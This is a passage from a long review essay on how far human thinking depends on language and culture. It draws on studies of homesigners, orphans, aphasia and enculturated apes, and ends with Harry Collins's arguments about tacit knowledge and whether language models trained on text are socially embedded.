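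The homesigners did well on tasks that seem closely related to reasoning about false beliefs. They could identify the picture the experimenter saw on the far side of a card, and they were as good as the other groups at choosing how a toy truck looked from the experimenter's seat. The experimenter also photographed a toy duck on a chair, then replaced the duck with a truck while the print was developing face down. All the homesigners knew that the photograph would show the duck. So they could keep track of what an outdated picture showed, but they did not do the same with an outdated belief.

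The difference between the groups is less certain than the homesigners' zero scores make it look. Half the hearing adults failed the task with the cookies, and if each of the four homesigners had also had an even chance of passing, all four would have failed one time in sixteen. A later conference paper by Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, reached the same conclusion with 35 participants, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The hearing adults' failures also suggest that having a language from birth isn't enough to pass, and that schooling or dealings with strangers may help.

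Studies of deaf children offer similar evidence. Some have deaf parents and sign from birth, while most have hearing parents and learn to sign late. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared the two groups in studies of 100 and 39 participants, testing their understanding of other people's thoughts with pictures to keep the language simple. The late signers did worse, even after the researchers took account of grammar, spatial ability and self-control. However, a 2025 review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age they learned to sign did not predict performance on harder tests, such as understanding sarcasm. The review criticises that study, partly because its written format may have favoured good readers.

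The most informative evidence comes from following the same people over time. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied adolescent and adult users of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. They tested understanding of false belief with a picture story in which one boy moves a toy while another is out of the room. At first, the adults who had learned an early form of the language used few signs for mental states, such as "know" or "think", and failed the test. Those who learned more of these signs over the two years also improved on the test. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, attributes the new vocabulary to contact with younger signers. These adults already had decades of social experience, so another two years of it is unlikely to explain their improvement.

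The improvement had limits. Gagne and Coppola tested five first-cohort signers who had taken the cookie and matchbox test ten years earlier, and the signers did no better the second time. They may have learned to follow a familiar kind of story rather than to predict what a person in front of them would do. Early signers could still represent other points of view. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* (Kocab, Pyers and Senghas, 2015) reports that both cohorts easily switched between several characters' perspectives when telling a story. Researchers have not checked whether these signers have the implicit grasp of false belief that some psychologists measure by where people look. The evidence is strongest for deliberate, explicit predictions of what a mistaken person will do. Language seems to help people learn to make these predictions, perhaps because people usually find out what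 others think by being told.

### Remembering where things are

Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, tested whether words for places help children to think about places. They studied homesigners in Istanbul, deaf children whose hearing parents had not exposed them to sign language. They first asked five of these homesigners and ten hearing children to describe short films, such as one in which a toolbox moves onto a school bus. The homesigners showed movement towards or away from something in 65 per cent of their gesture sentences, and the hearing children in 59 per cent of their sentences. But only 3 per cent of the homesigners' sentences showed where one thing ended up in relation to another, compared with 28 per cent for the hearing children.

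A second study used two boxes with three shelves each. The child watched the experimenter put a "winner" card on one shelf of the first box, then had to find the winner on the same shelf of the second. The experimenter never used words such as "top" or "middle". When the cards looked alike, thirteen homesigners, aged five and a half on average, chose correctly 45 per cent of the time, and thirteen hearing children did so 74 per cent of the time. When the cards had patterns that suggested a wrong answer, the homesigners were right 42 per cent of the time and the hearing children 54 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The homesigners were also worse at remembering the shelf in the first box, getting it right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the hearing children.

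Gentner and colleagues had closely matched the two groups on a test of fitting shapes together in the mind. The deaf children were also eight months older on average and had more practice, so a general lag in spatial ability is unlikely to explain the result. But as the researchers acknowledge, the deaf children had missed much else that language brings. The two groups' scores also overlapped a lot. With the plain cards, only five of the hearing children and three of the homesigners clearly did better than chance. The study also cannot show whether the homesigners would catch up later.

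Research on adults suggests that some spatial difficulties last. Pyers and colleagues tested both Nicaraguan cohorts in 2010. In one task, described by Medical Xpress (2010), a participant watched the experimenter hide an object in a cup in one corner of a small room with one red wall and three black ones. The experimenter then blindfolded the participant, turned them round until they lost their bearings, and had them find the object. The second cohort did better, although the first was older. Signers who marked left and right consistently also tended to do better. This is a correlation, and other things could have changed between the cohorts, such as the quality of the school. Hyde, Winkler-Rhoades and colleagues (2011) studied a deaf boy who had reached the age of 13 with no language and no schooling. He could show how many objects were in a scene but not how they were arranged, and he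 failed a similar search after losing his bearings. As with Victor, the evidence is weaker because almost nothing is known about his early life.

### Care and schooling

Children in badly run orphanages hear a language every day, but few adults talk to them for long. A review of this research in a paper on orangutans (Schuppli, Forss and colleagues, 2017) reports deficits in these children's language, emotional development and intelligence. The best evidence about causes comes from *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007), a study of 136 infants and toddlers living in institutions in Bucharest. The researchers chose half at random to move to foster families. At four and a half, average IQ was 81 in the foster group and 73 in the group assigned to stay. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109.

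The foster care experiment assigned children at random, so it is stronger evidence of cause than anything from the homesigners. It is harder to tell which part of foster care made the difference, because the experiment changed affection, play, conversation and reasons to explore all at once. The homesigners' ordinary working lives suggest that family care can provide much of the same benefit without a conventional language, but nobody has compared the two groups directly.

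The effect of schooling on IQ is easier to measure. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. People with higher scores tend to stay at school longer, so it included only studies that had some way to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. Studies that controlled for an earlier test score found that an extra year of education added about 1 IQ point. Studies of laws that made pupils stay at school longer found about 2 points. Comparisons of children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school found about 5 points, though most of these tested the children soon afterwards.

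A gain of a few IQ points per year of schooling is a large effect if the gains accumulate, but the studies could not establish that they do. The studies also don't show whether schooling improves reasoning in general or only particular skills that IQ tests measure. All the participants already had a language and a culture, so we can't infer from the result what someone without either could do. But the result is evidence against the idea that people need only a minimum of culture, beyond which more makes no difference.

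### What nobody has to teach

Some abilities appear far too early for culture to explain them. Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 sounds and showed them pictures of 4 or 12 objects. The babies looked longer at the picture that matched the number of sounds. Infants also expect an object to hold together as it moves and not to vanish from one place and appear in another. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, attribute these expectations to an inborn system for representing objects, which can track only about three at a time, about the number at which the homesigners' accuracy began to fall.

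The recent study *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who were exposed to their first language late did worse even with very small numbers of objects. The adult homesigners had never acquired a conventional language, yet they had no such trouble with cards showing one, two or three items. The children's difficulty may be a delay that they make up with experience, or it may come from the particular task. The finding is not yet a good reason to think that the ability to represent small quantities comes from language.

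Homesigners also invent gestures that have some of the structure of a language, including regular ways of marking the subject of a sentence. Abner, Namboodiripad and colleagues studied four child homesigners, about eight years old on average, and found that each had built a system of reusable handshapes and movements for marking number, similar to the way English adds "-s" to a noun. Homesigners' mothers are probably not the source of the grammar, since Carrigan and Coppola (2017) found that they were poor at understanding their grown-up children's gestures.

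Homesigners' inventions still fall well short of a full language. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) found that their number gestures are exact up to three and approximate after that, so inventing these gestures did not give them a way to count. Nicaraguan Sign Language became much richer once signers could talk to one another and pass the language on to new children.

### Thinking after language is lost

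The strongest case against giving language a central place in thought comes from adults. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) relies partly on brain imaging. Certain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, become active when a person reads or listens to sentences. They respond little or not at all when the same person does arithmetic, solves a logic puzzle or thinks about what someone else believes. If people needed sentences to think, we would expect these areas to be active during such tasks.

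Imaging alone cannot show that an ability would survive without those areas, so Fedorenko and colleagues turn to people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with large injuries on the left side of the brain. The men had great difficulty with grammar and could not reliably tell who had done what to whom in a sentence. Yet all three could do basic arithmetic, including calculations with brackets and ones in which the order of the numbers matters. Other people with severe aphasia can work out causes and effects, or pass tests of false belief.

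Fedorenko and colleagues add that language isn't sufficient for thought either, since some people speak fluently but reason poorly. They also argue that languages look designed for communication. For example, common words tend to be short and related words tend to be close together in a sentence, which makes language easier to produce and understand. This argument is weaker than the others, because a tool well suited to communication could also be useful for thinking.

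Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten reply in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026) that the separation of language and thought in the adult brain does not show that thought developed independently of language, just as a cyclist who rides well without training wheels may still have needed them to learn. They argue that the brain may start to process sounds and grammar in specialised areas as people become expert at handling them. They cite the studies of homesigners' difficulties with false belief and spatial reasoning, and note that people who become aphasic as adults do not have pronounced difficulties with theory of mind. They propose that language helps people learn to understand other minds, and that this understanding then survives the loss of language.

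This reply is right that evidence from adults does not refute the developmental claim. The three men with aphasia had learned arithmetic as children, when they could speak, probably from teachers who talked to them. Their case shows that people can still do arithmetic after losing most of their language, but not that anyone could learn it without language. The homesigners' trouble with exact number suggests that this would be difficult.

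Lupyan and colleagues also make the stronger claim that adults go on using language to think. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did badly at nonverbal reasoning, or at noticing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, and others in which blocking language made it harder for healthy people to learn rules. The aphasia studies are hard to interpret, because a stroke that destroys language often damages neighbouring areas as well. One person who reasons well without language is better evidence about whether reasoning requires it than many people who reason badly. The experiments that block language in healthy people are more convincing, and the counting study by Frank and colleagues is one of the clearest. These experiments suggest that words help with some kinds of thinking, but people could still manage other kinds without them.

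The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fedorenko and colleagues call language a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge, so they can agree that a child without language will miss a great deal. They deny that language gives rise to the human capacity for complex thought. Lupyan and colleagues hold that the vocabulary of a language supplies ready-made abstractions, such as number words, which few people could invent and which change what a learner can think about. They also use this to explain why text is such good training material for machines. The evidence from homesigners cannot fully settle this disagreement. Homesigners may fail the cookie test because nobody has told them what people think, or because they need words such as "believe" to think about it. In both explanations the ability depends on language during development, but only in the second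 is language part of how the thinking works.

### Language, company or neither

Every homesigner in these studies grew up among family and neighbours, so the studies can show that an ability develops without a conventional language, but not that it develops without other people. This limit applies to seeing things from another person's position, remembering what a photograph will show, and even inventing a grammar. The newborns' rough sense of number is one of the few abilities discussed here that clearly needs neither language nor upbringing, and keeping track of two or three objects is probably another.

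The evidence that an ability depends on something a culture supplies is strongest for understanding exact numbers above three or four, which requires a counting system that children almost always learn through language. Explicit reasoning about false beliefs probably depends on language too, though the samples are small and schooling also seems to matter. The evidence that spatial reasoning depends on language is suggestive, and it applies to particular tasks rather than to all spatial thought, since adult homesigners can mentally rotate shapes as well as their hearing relatives and friends can.

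The Bucharest experiment showed that social contact makes a large difference to how children score on intelligence tests, but nobody has separated the part of that effect that comes from conversation. The developmental claim is true of some normal human abilities and false of others. People can be intelligent before they have a language. The four homesigners who could not repeat a sequence of seven knocks earned their own money, knew what it was worth, and had each worked out a way to tell other people about the world.

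## What do comparisons with apes show?

Homesigners and orphans all have human brains, so studies of them cannot show how much of the difference between people and other animals comes from culture and how much from an inherited capacity to absorb it. To separate the two, researchers compare children with great apes, and apes raised by their mothers with apes raised by people.

### Sixteen tasks for three species

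Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Ten of the sixteen tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as the cups hiding it swapped places, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to pull in food. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube, using someone's pointing to find a reward, or looking where someone else looked.

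If humans are simply cleverer than apes in general, the children should have done better at everything. If humans are specially equipped to learn from one another, children too young for school should have done better mainly on the social tasks. The second prediction came closer. These are the percentages of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
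| Social tasks, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Following gaze and goals | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Much of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from copying, which the battery tested with only three trials. Without copying, their lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The average for the physical tasks also hides some differences. Chimpanzees were far better at using the stick (74 per cent against 23), while children were better at working out from a rattle which cup held the food (85 per cent against 61). Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

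A human ran all the tests, which could have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects. A harder problem is that the children had been talking for about a year and adults had been showing them things all their lives, so they already had a culture even though they had not started school. The results therefore show that two-year-olds are very good at learning from people, but they don't show whether the children inherited this skill or acquired it.

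### Monkeys and ravens

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 macaques and 5 baboons largely matched the apes on the same tests, even though apes have larger brains than monkeys. None of the monkeys used the stick, and they hardly ever copied a solution. But the macaques beat the chimpanzees on following gaze and goals, mostly because they looked up more often when the experimenter did. Schmitt and her co-authors point out that this may be a simple reflex. They also warn that many of the tasks came from research on what is special about children, and may have been too hard to reveal differences between other species.

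In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for eight ravens that two of the researchers had raised by hand. The ravens did about as well as the apes except on the spatial tasks, and they did as well at four months old as at sixteen. In another study, four species of parrot performed no better than chance on any part of the battery, although parrots do well in other experiments. Pika and colleagues suspect that upbringing and trust affect performance. The people who tested the ravens had raised them, whereas the parrots had many testers, some of them strangers.

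These results weaken the 2007 finding that toddlers and chimpanzees are equally good with physical things, but not the finding that children are unusually good at learning from people. A set of tests that barely separates macaques from chimpanzees might also miss real differences between chimpanzees and children. Pika and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the original data from chimpanzees and children, which did not find that the tasks measured one physical ability and one social ability.

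### Apes raised by people

Some apes have had something like a human upbringing, and researchers call them "enculturated" too. The best known is Kanzi, a bonobo. As an infant, he watched researchers teach the female who was raising him to use a board of symbols that stood for English words. The lessons weren't meant for Kanzi, but he learned the symbols. *Great ape enculturation studies* (Berio and Moore, 2023) describes reports that his board eventually had about 450 symbols, of which he used 30 or 40 a day, and that he understood spoken English about as well as a child of two and a half. For example, he responded differently to "Put the tomato in the oil" and "Put some oil in the tomato".

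Kanzi's progress stopped at about the point where children's grammar starts to develop quickly. When someone asked him to fetch the tomato and the oil, he usually brought only one. His own messages stayed short and showed no sign of grammar. When he wanted a ball, for example, his message was "Kanzi, ball".

Experimenters taught Sheba, a laboratory chimpanzee, to match sweets with placards, and then with numerals up to 8. After two and a half years of such tasks, she used numerals to show how many oranges experimenters had hidden in three places, without any training for that test. She also did simple sums without being taught. In another experiment, chimpanzees chose between two amounts of food and received the one they had not chosen. They found it hard to choose the smaller amount when they could see the food, but succeeded when numerals replaced it. So a human invention changed what chimpanzees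 could do, much as a counting list does for people. But Sheba learned only a few numerals, and these experiments do not show that she understood that the list could go on.

Apes raised by people also become better at imitation. *Imitative learning of actions on objects by children, chimpanzees, and enculturated chimpanzees* (Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger, 1993) compared three apes raised in a human-like environment with three raised mostly among other apes, and with 16 children. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reports that the apes raised by people copied many simple, familiar actions, while the other apes failed to copy most of them. Children of two and a half were still almost twice as accurate as the apes raised by people.

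Subiaul reviewed many such studies and found that apes raised by people are good at copying actions they can already do but poor at copying new ones. Viki, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human home, would copy an action at once if she had done it before in another situation. Chantek, an orangutan who had learned some sign language, matched 90 per cent of large body movements but only 34 per cent of movements of a particular body part, such as a finger. Lili, a chimpanzee, failed to copy someone who put a straw in a bowl and covered it with a lid, although she could easily make each movement. Children reliably copy new actions and gestures by about 18 months.

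All this evidence comes from a handful of animals, and the apes that grew up with people were not chosen at random. Panbanisha, Kanzi's half-sister, went to a human carer because her mother had rejected her. Her English eventually became better than his, but researchers tested him more, so most of the published evidence is about Kanzi. Some famous claims rest on anecdotes. There is no credible evidence that Koko, a gorilla, could read, though a 2011 video seems to show her choosing between handwritten plans for enlarging her family.

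The comparison group is also a problem. Many of the apes without a human upbringing live in zoos, and some critics liken them to children in orphanages. If they are right, part of the apparent benefit of living with people may really be the harm of living in a zoo, though Subiaul finds no direct evidence of such harm. These problems make it hard to say how large the gains are. The failures are more informative, because many of the human-raised apes had years of attention from people who badly wanted them to succeed.

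### Stone flakes

Our ancestors were striking sharp flakes from stones by about 2.6 million years ago. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, tested whether chimpanzees would work out how to do this on their own. They gave eleven chimpanzees in Zambia and Norway a hammer, a suitable stone, and food in boxes that opened only with a sharp edge. The chimpanzees tried to open the boxes with their hands, teeth and sticks, but none made a flake. Eight of them also found a ready-made flake beside the box. None used it, and they handled the flakes for only about half a minute in total.

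At least eight of the eleven had grown up with their own mothers. The other three had once lived with people, in poorly recorded conditions. By contrast, Kanzi, Panbanisha and an orangutan called Abang all learned to make and use flakes. Abang watched nine demonstrations of cutting, including one in which his keeper guided his hand, and seven of flake-making. He then struck four flakes in a row and cut the rope with one. Kanzi also saw demonstrations, and later found his own method, throwing the stone hard at the floor.

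These three apes had both a human upbringing and demonstrations, and most of the eleven chimpanzees had neither. No ape in the experiments was raised by people but shown no demonstration, or raised by its mother and shown one, so the results can't establish that upbringing made the difference. Bandini and colleagues therefore conclude that chimpanzees may need a human upbringing, demonstrations or both.

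In an earlier experiment, 6 of 11 untrained capuchin monkeys made stone flakes, and 3 of 15 used stones to cut their way into a box. If chimpanzees were as likely as capuchins to make flakes, the chance that all eleven chimpanzees would fail is about 1 in 5,000. Capuchins readily bang new objects against hard surfaces, and this habit may take the place of the lessons Abang received.

### Is the ability to learn from others itself learned?

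Michael Tomasello, who helped develop the 2007 test battery, thinks that much of children's talent for learning from other people is inherited. In his view, humans evolved both the skill and the desire to share goals and attention with others, which he calls "shared intentionality". Two people carrying a table, for example, share a goal, and each keeps track of the other's part in it. Tomasello thinks this capacity helps children understand that a person who points is trying to help them, and that it makes language and culture possible. He also thinks that humans evolved to imitate others exactly.

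An experiment in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* (1993) fits his view. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees watched a person use a rake to get an object, with some seeing one way of using it and some another. The children copied the way they had seen. The chimpanzees did better than chimpanzees who had seen no demonstration, but they used the rake in the same way whichever demonstration they had watched. They seem to have learned what a rake can do without copying how the person used it. Children even copy steps that serve no purpose, which Tomasello (2016) explains in *Cultural Learning Redux* as a way of identifying with the group.

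The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn to imitate, much as they learn to read. Babies can't see their own faces, so it is puzzling how they know which movement matches someone else's smile. On Heyes's account, the baby smiles, an adult smiles back, and the baby gradually connects the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one. Western parents often copy their babies during the first year. Heyes thinks that babies inherit a tendency to pay attention to people and general powers of learning, and that culture supplies most of the rest. She and Tomasello agree that an adult's understanding of other minds depends on culture and language, but they disagree about imitation and about earlier, simpler kinds of mind-reading.

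In 1977 two psychologists reported that newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, which seemed to show that the ability to imitate is inherited. A 2016 study found that newborns were just as likely to respond with some other movement. Berio and Moore take this as evidence against an inborn ability to imitate, but Subiaul objects that some of the studies that found no imitation showed newborns too many gestures and gave them too little time to respond.

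Apes are a useful comparison because they lack whatever humans have evolved since the two lineages separated. If an ape raised by people acquires an ability, that ability does not require a uniquely human adaptation, though humans may still have evolved to learn it more easily. If the ape fails despite having had much the same experience as a human child, the reason is probably an inherited difference.

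The evidence on pointing favours Heyes. Apes raised by people do well on tests where they must find food that someone is pointing at, while zoo apes often fail. Tomasello concluded from such failures that apes do not understand communication that is meant to help, but even ordinary chimpanzees do better than chance when given more time to think. Berio and Moore suggest that apes fail mainly because they look to objects rather than people for information, and that living with people changes where they look.

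The evidence on imitation is harder to interpret. Berio and Moore think it also favours Heyes. Subiaul thinks it counts against her, because years of practice at copying familiar actions did not enable apes to copy new ones, and chimpanzees' basic skills with objects overlap a good deal with those of a two-and-a-half-year-old child. Subiaul accepts that Heyes's theory explains part of this pattern, since familiar movements should be the easiest to copy if a learner has to connect seeing with doing separately for each movement. The theory has more trouble explaining how easily children copy new gestures. But it isn't clear that any of these apes had as much practice as a baby gets from being copied by its parents.

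A better test would be to give young apes that practice from birth and then see whether they could copy a new gesture at the first attempt. If they could, this would be strong evidence for Heyes. If they couldn't, this would suggest an inherited difference, but not necessarily the one Tomasello proposes, since the apes might struggle with planning movements or with memory. This experiment is unlikely to be run, because raising apes like human children now seems hard to defend. Berio and Moore suggest studying orphaned apes that sanctuary staff have already raised by hand, and recording whether these apes look at people more than other apes do.

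Kanzi is a problem for both theories. Neither Tomasello nor Heyes believes that children inherit knowledge of grammar. But Kanzi heard a great deal of English and stopped at the level of a toddler, so children probably inherit something that helps them go further. It could be specific to language or more general, such as a better working memory.

### Cleverness and accumulated knowledge

The American anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success more to cumulative culture than to individual brainpower. One of his best-known examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose ships became trapped in ice in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s. The whole crew died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The men had ordinary intelligence and a very strong motive to find food, but they lacked techniques for hunting seals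 and making warm clothes that had taken many generations to develop. Henrich adds that once survival depended on such knowledge, natural selection favoured brains that were good at acquiring it. The 2007 study fits his argument well, since the toddlers stood out most at copying other people.

The strongest reply is that the case of Franklin's men shows that individual intelligence is insufficient, but not that it matters little. Somebody had to notice each fault in a harpoon and think of a remedy. Each new hunter then had to understand the harpoon well enough to use it in unfamiliar conditions. Homing pigeons also improve their routes over several generations, but this has not led them to improve much else. In *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, de Saint-Laurent (2015) similarly objects that Tomasello neglects general abilities such as forming concepts and controlling attention. She notes that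 descriptions of what apes can do rarely dwell on how long it took to teach them.

A study of orangutans suggests that Henrich and his critics may both be partly right. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so their young have more chances to learn from others. For *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (2016), Forss, Willems and colleagues gave 33 zoo orangutans up to seven physical problems to solve alone. The Sumatrans' odds of success were more than six times as high as the Borneans'. All the animals were born in zoos and raised by their mothers in similar conditions, so the difference is probably inherited. Forss and colleagues propose that evolving to learn better from others also made the Sumatrans better at learning alone. A comparison of only two species can't rule out other explanations, such as the slightly smaller brains of some Bornean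 orangutans. But if the proposal is correct, a long evolutionary history of social learning can produce individual intelligence.

However that dispute turns out, apes provide good evidence that a human upbringing is not sufficient for a human-like mind. Kanzi spent decades among people who talked to him, and a child in his place would have been speaking in full sentences by the age of four. So developing such a mind also depends on the learner's own abilities. A machine's abilities differ from an ape's, so it need not have the same limits as Kanzi. But putting a machine among people, or having it watch experts at work, will help only if it is built to learn from what they do.

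## Does learning from text count as joining a community?

Kanzi spent his life among people and picked up only a little of their language. Language models have never lived among people, yet they have taken in more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins (2018) argued that intelligence has a social basis that the AI of the time did not reproduce. The website Conversational Leadership quotes the book's two main predictions. The first is that a computer must be fully embedded in ordinary human society before it can speak a natural language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and match human intelligence as a whole. The second is that incremental progress with current techniques will not achieve this embedding.

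In an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, Collins based his reasoning on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's picture of the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, in which the higher levels influence what the lower ones find. Collins added a top level made up of the brains of everyone else in a person's social groups. Someone can recognise a cricket bat only because other people have cricket bats and talk about them. Engineers who copy a single brain leave this level out, and he thought they would have to build machines that could take part in social life.

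### Learning to talk like a physicist

The argument depends on tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group would copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode. This shortened one of the leads, which lowered its inductance, so the laser might work. They could copy the habit without knowing anything about inductance. The explanation became widely understood only later, and by then anyone could read it. But Collins and Thorne expect new tacit knowledge to keep appearing as long as people try new things.

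Collins acquired some of this knowledge himself. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space caused by events such as colliding black holes. By the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them, though he was not a physicist. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in a specialist group's language, gained by talking with the group for a long time without practising the specialism.

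They illustrate it with an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, and that the extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that the large detectors would need, and it had not. He then asked whether this might add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it might, but considered it a matter of engineering. Collins hadn't discovered the problem himself, since he had based his case on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he knew enough to see where Barish's argument was open to attack.

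Collins and others test such expertise with the imitation game, a Turing test in which the pretender is a person. A member of a group questions another member and someone posing as one, and tries to tell them apart. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in the mid-2000s. In a second game, which he reports in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he, specialists, other physicists and other sociologists answered eight technical questions set by a Cardiff professor. His marks compared well with the specialists'.

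Collins and Evans report that the first game excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. So Collins showed that he could discuss the physics, but not that he could do it. A current language model would probably have less trouble with the excluded mathematics than he would.

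Collins and Evans hold that in principle a person can become as fluent as any practitioner through language alone. They had some doubts at first, and in 2007 they looked for the limits of this claim by running imitation games with people who had been blind from an early age. To their surprise, they found none. They also imagine a lion cub that can hold conversations and grows up among people. It could learn to talk about chairs as people do, even though its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one.

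This part of Collins's theory surprisingly helps the case for language models. If the lion cub doesn't need to sit on chairs to understand talk about them, then a machine's lack of a body may not matter much either. Collins would object that the cub learns by talking with people who sit on chairs, and that its language would slowly go wrong if it lost touch with them. His disagreement with the defenders of language models is therefore mainly about whether writing can replace conversation.

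### "I field at short leg"

Collins recommended tests that would stop people being enchanted by computers. One uses Google Translate to turn an English sentence into another language and back. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, describes what happened to "I field at short leg", which a cricketer might say about standing very close to the batter. The sentence survived translation into Hindi and Afrikaans, the languages of places where cricket is popular, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". When Baum tried the Chinese again, he got "I am in short leg field". He knew very little about cricket, but he could see that this was wrong because "field" had changed from a verb to a noun. He concluded that the program had no model of grammar, let alone of cricket.

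Another test used the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small". Anyone translating this into French has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy, which is masculine, or the suitcase, which is feminine. Google Translate wrongly translated "it" as the trophy. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, attributed this to ignorance of the social world of trophies and suitcases. He acknowledged that programs could by then solve about 90 per cent of puzzles of this kind, but he suspected that engineers had patched the problem rather than solved it.

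Neither test would disenchant many people now. A current language model can explain where short leg is and translate the sentence into French for readers who have never watched cricket. Collins predicted that no machine would be fluent, pass a severe Turing test and have full human-like intelligence without being embedded in society. Strictly speaking, that prediction stands until a machine does all three. But he offered the bad translations as evidence that fluency itself was out of reach, and language models became fluent without first joining a society, so the part about fluency has failed.

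Collins also told BCS that he didn't think AI would reach the third of his six levels "by the current means", a prediction that has not held up well either. A machine at this level repairs people's broken or incomplete speech as skilfully as people repair its output. His example is a calculator that converts his height of 69 inches into 175.26 centimetres. He rounds the answer to 175 without thinking, because nobody's height is that exact, but the calculator can't make such allowances for him. Language models now make many of these allowances and can usually work out what a misspelt and half-finished request means, though it is still unclear whether they do so as well as people in every context. Collins wrote that he would be "delighted" to accept that a machine had simulated human intelligence if it passed a sufficiently demanding Turing test, with skilled judges who could ask about anything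 over a long period.

The second prediction, about embedding, may still be true. Today's language models are built on the transformer, a network design from 2017, so they did grow out of techniques that existed when the book appeared, and they are not full members of any society. But the prediction matters much less if a machine can become fluent without being embedded.

Collins revised the argument in a 2024 article. He accepts that language models come closer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, because they find patterns that human cultures have put into language. He now objects to where they get those patterns. A child learns from a few people who agree about what things are called, and a young scientist learns from a small group that is careful about whom it lets in. A language model learns from the internet, which contains every opinion. Collins imagines a newborn who can read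 and has the whole internet but no family. He thinks this child would never form a stable picture of the world, and he extends the point to moral understanding.

The revised argument is better, but it still seems to predict more confusion than models show. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every model answered no, though many people online say yes. Collins and Thorne suggest that either the written consensus was strong enough to produce this answer or developers had corrected the models by hand. In both cases, the models gave a stable answer without belonging to a family or a laboratory. The argument is stronger where experts have not yet written down what they think.

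### Knowing what not to read

Physicists cannot read every paper in their field, so they have to decide quickly which ones to ignore. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor which argued that detectors like LIGO's could not work as intended. One recipient said it was professionally done and its author knew how to write a scientific paper. All the recipients recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. Collins and Thorne give eight reasons for this, seven of them from the physicists. These include never having heard of the journal or the author, the author's thin record, tacit aspects of the style, and a small circle of people who all cited one another. The paper also attacked relativity, and physicists had long ago stopped taking such attacks seriously. Collins added the eighth reason, that training directs scientists' attention to some journals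 and away from others.

In Collins and Thorne's view, physicists learn to make these judgements mostly by talking in small groups, and language models have no access to that talk. But several of the reasons concern public facts that a program could check, such as what an author has published or whether a journal's contributors mainly cite each other. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources, but reply that physicists would not want to rely on statistics, because a new idea always looks improbable at first. When Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed that his detectors were vastly more sensitive than anyone believed, people listened partly because they respected him. One of the physicists who ignored the fringe paper mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein".

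One could easily compare a model with physicists directly by giving both a mixture of fringe papers and bold but respectable ones that none of them had seen. Collins and Thorne do not report such a comparison. They do identify the gossip about whose odd ideas are worth time as something a text-trained model is likely to lack, but they do not show how much worse its choices would be.

### Two questions about gravitational waves

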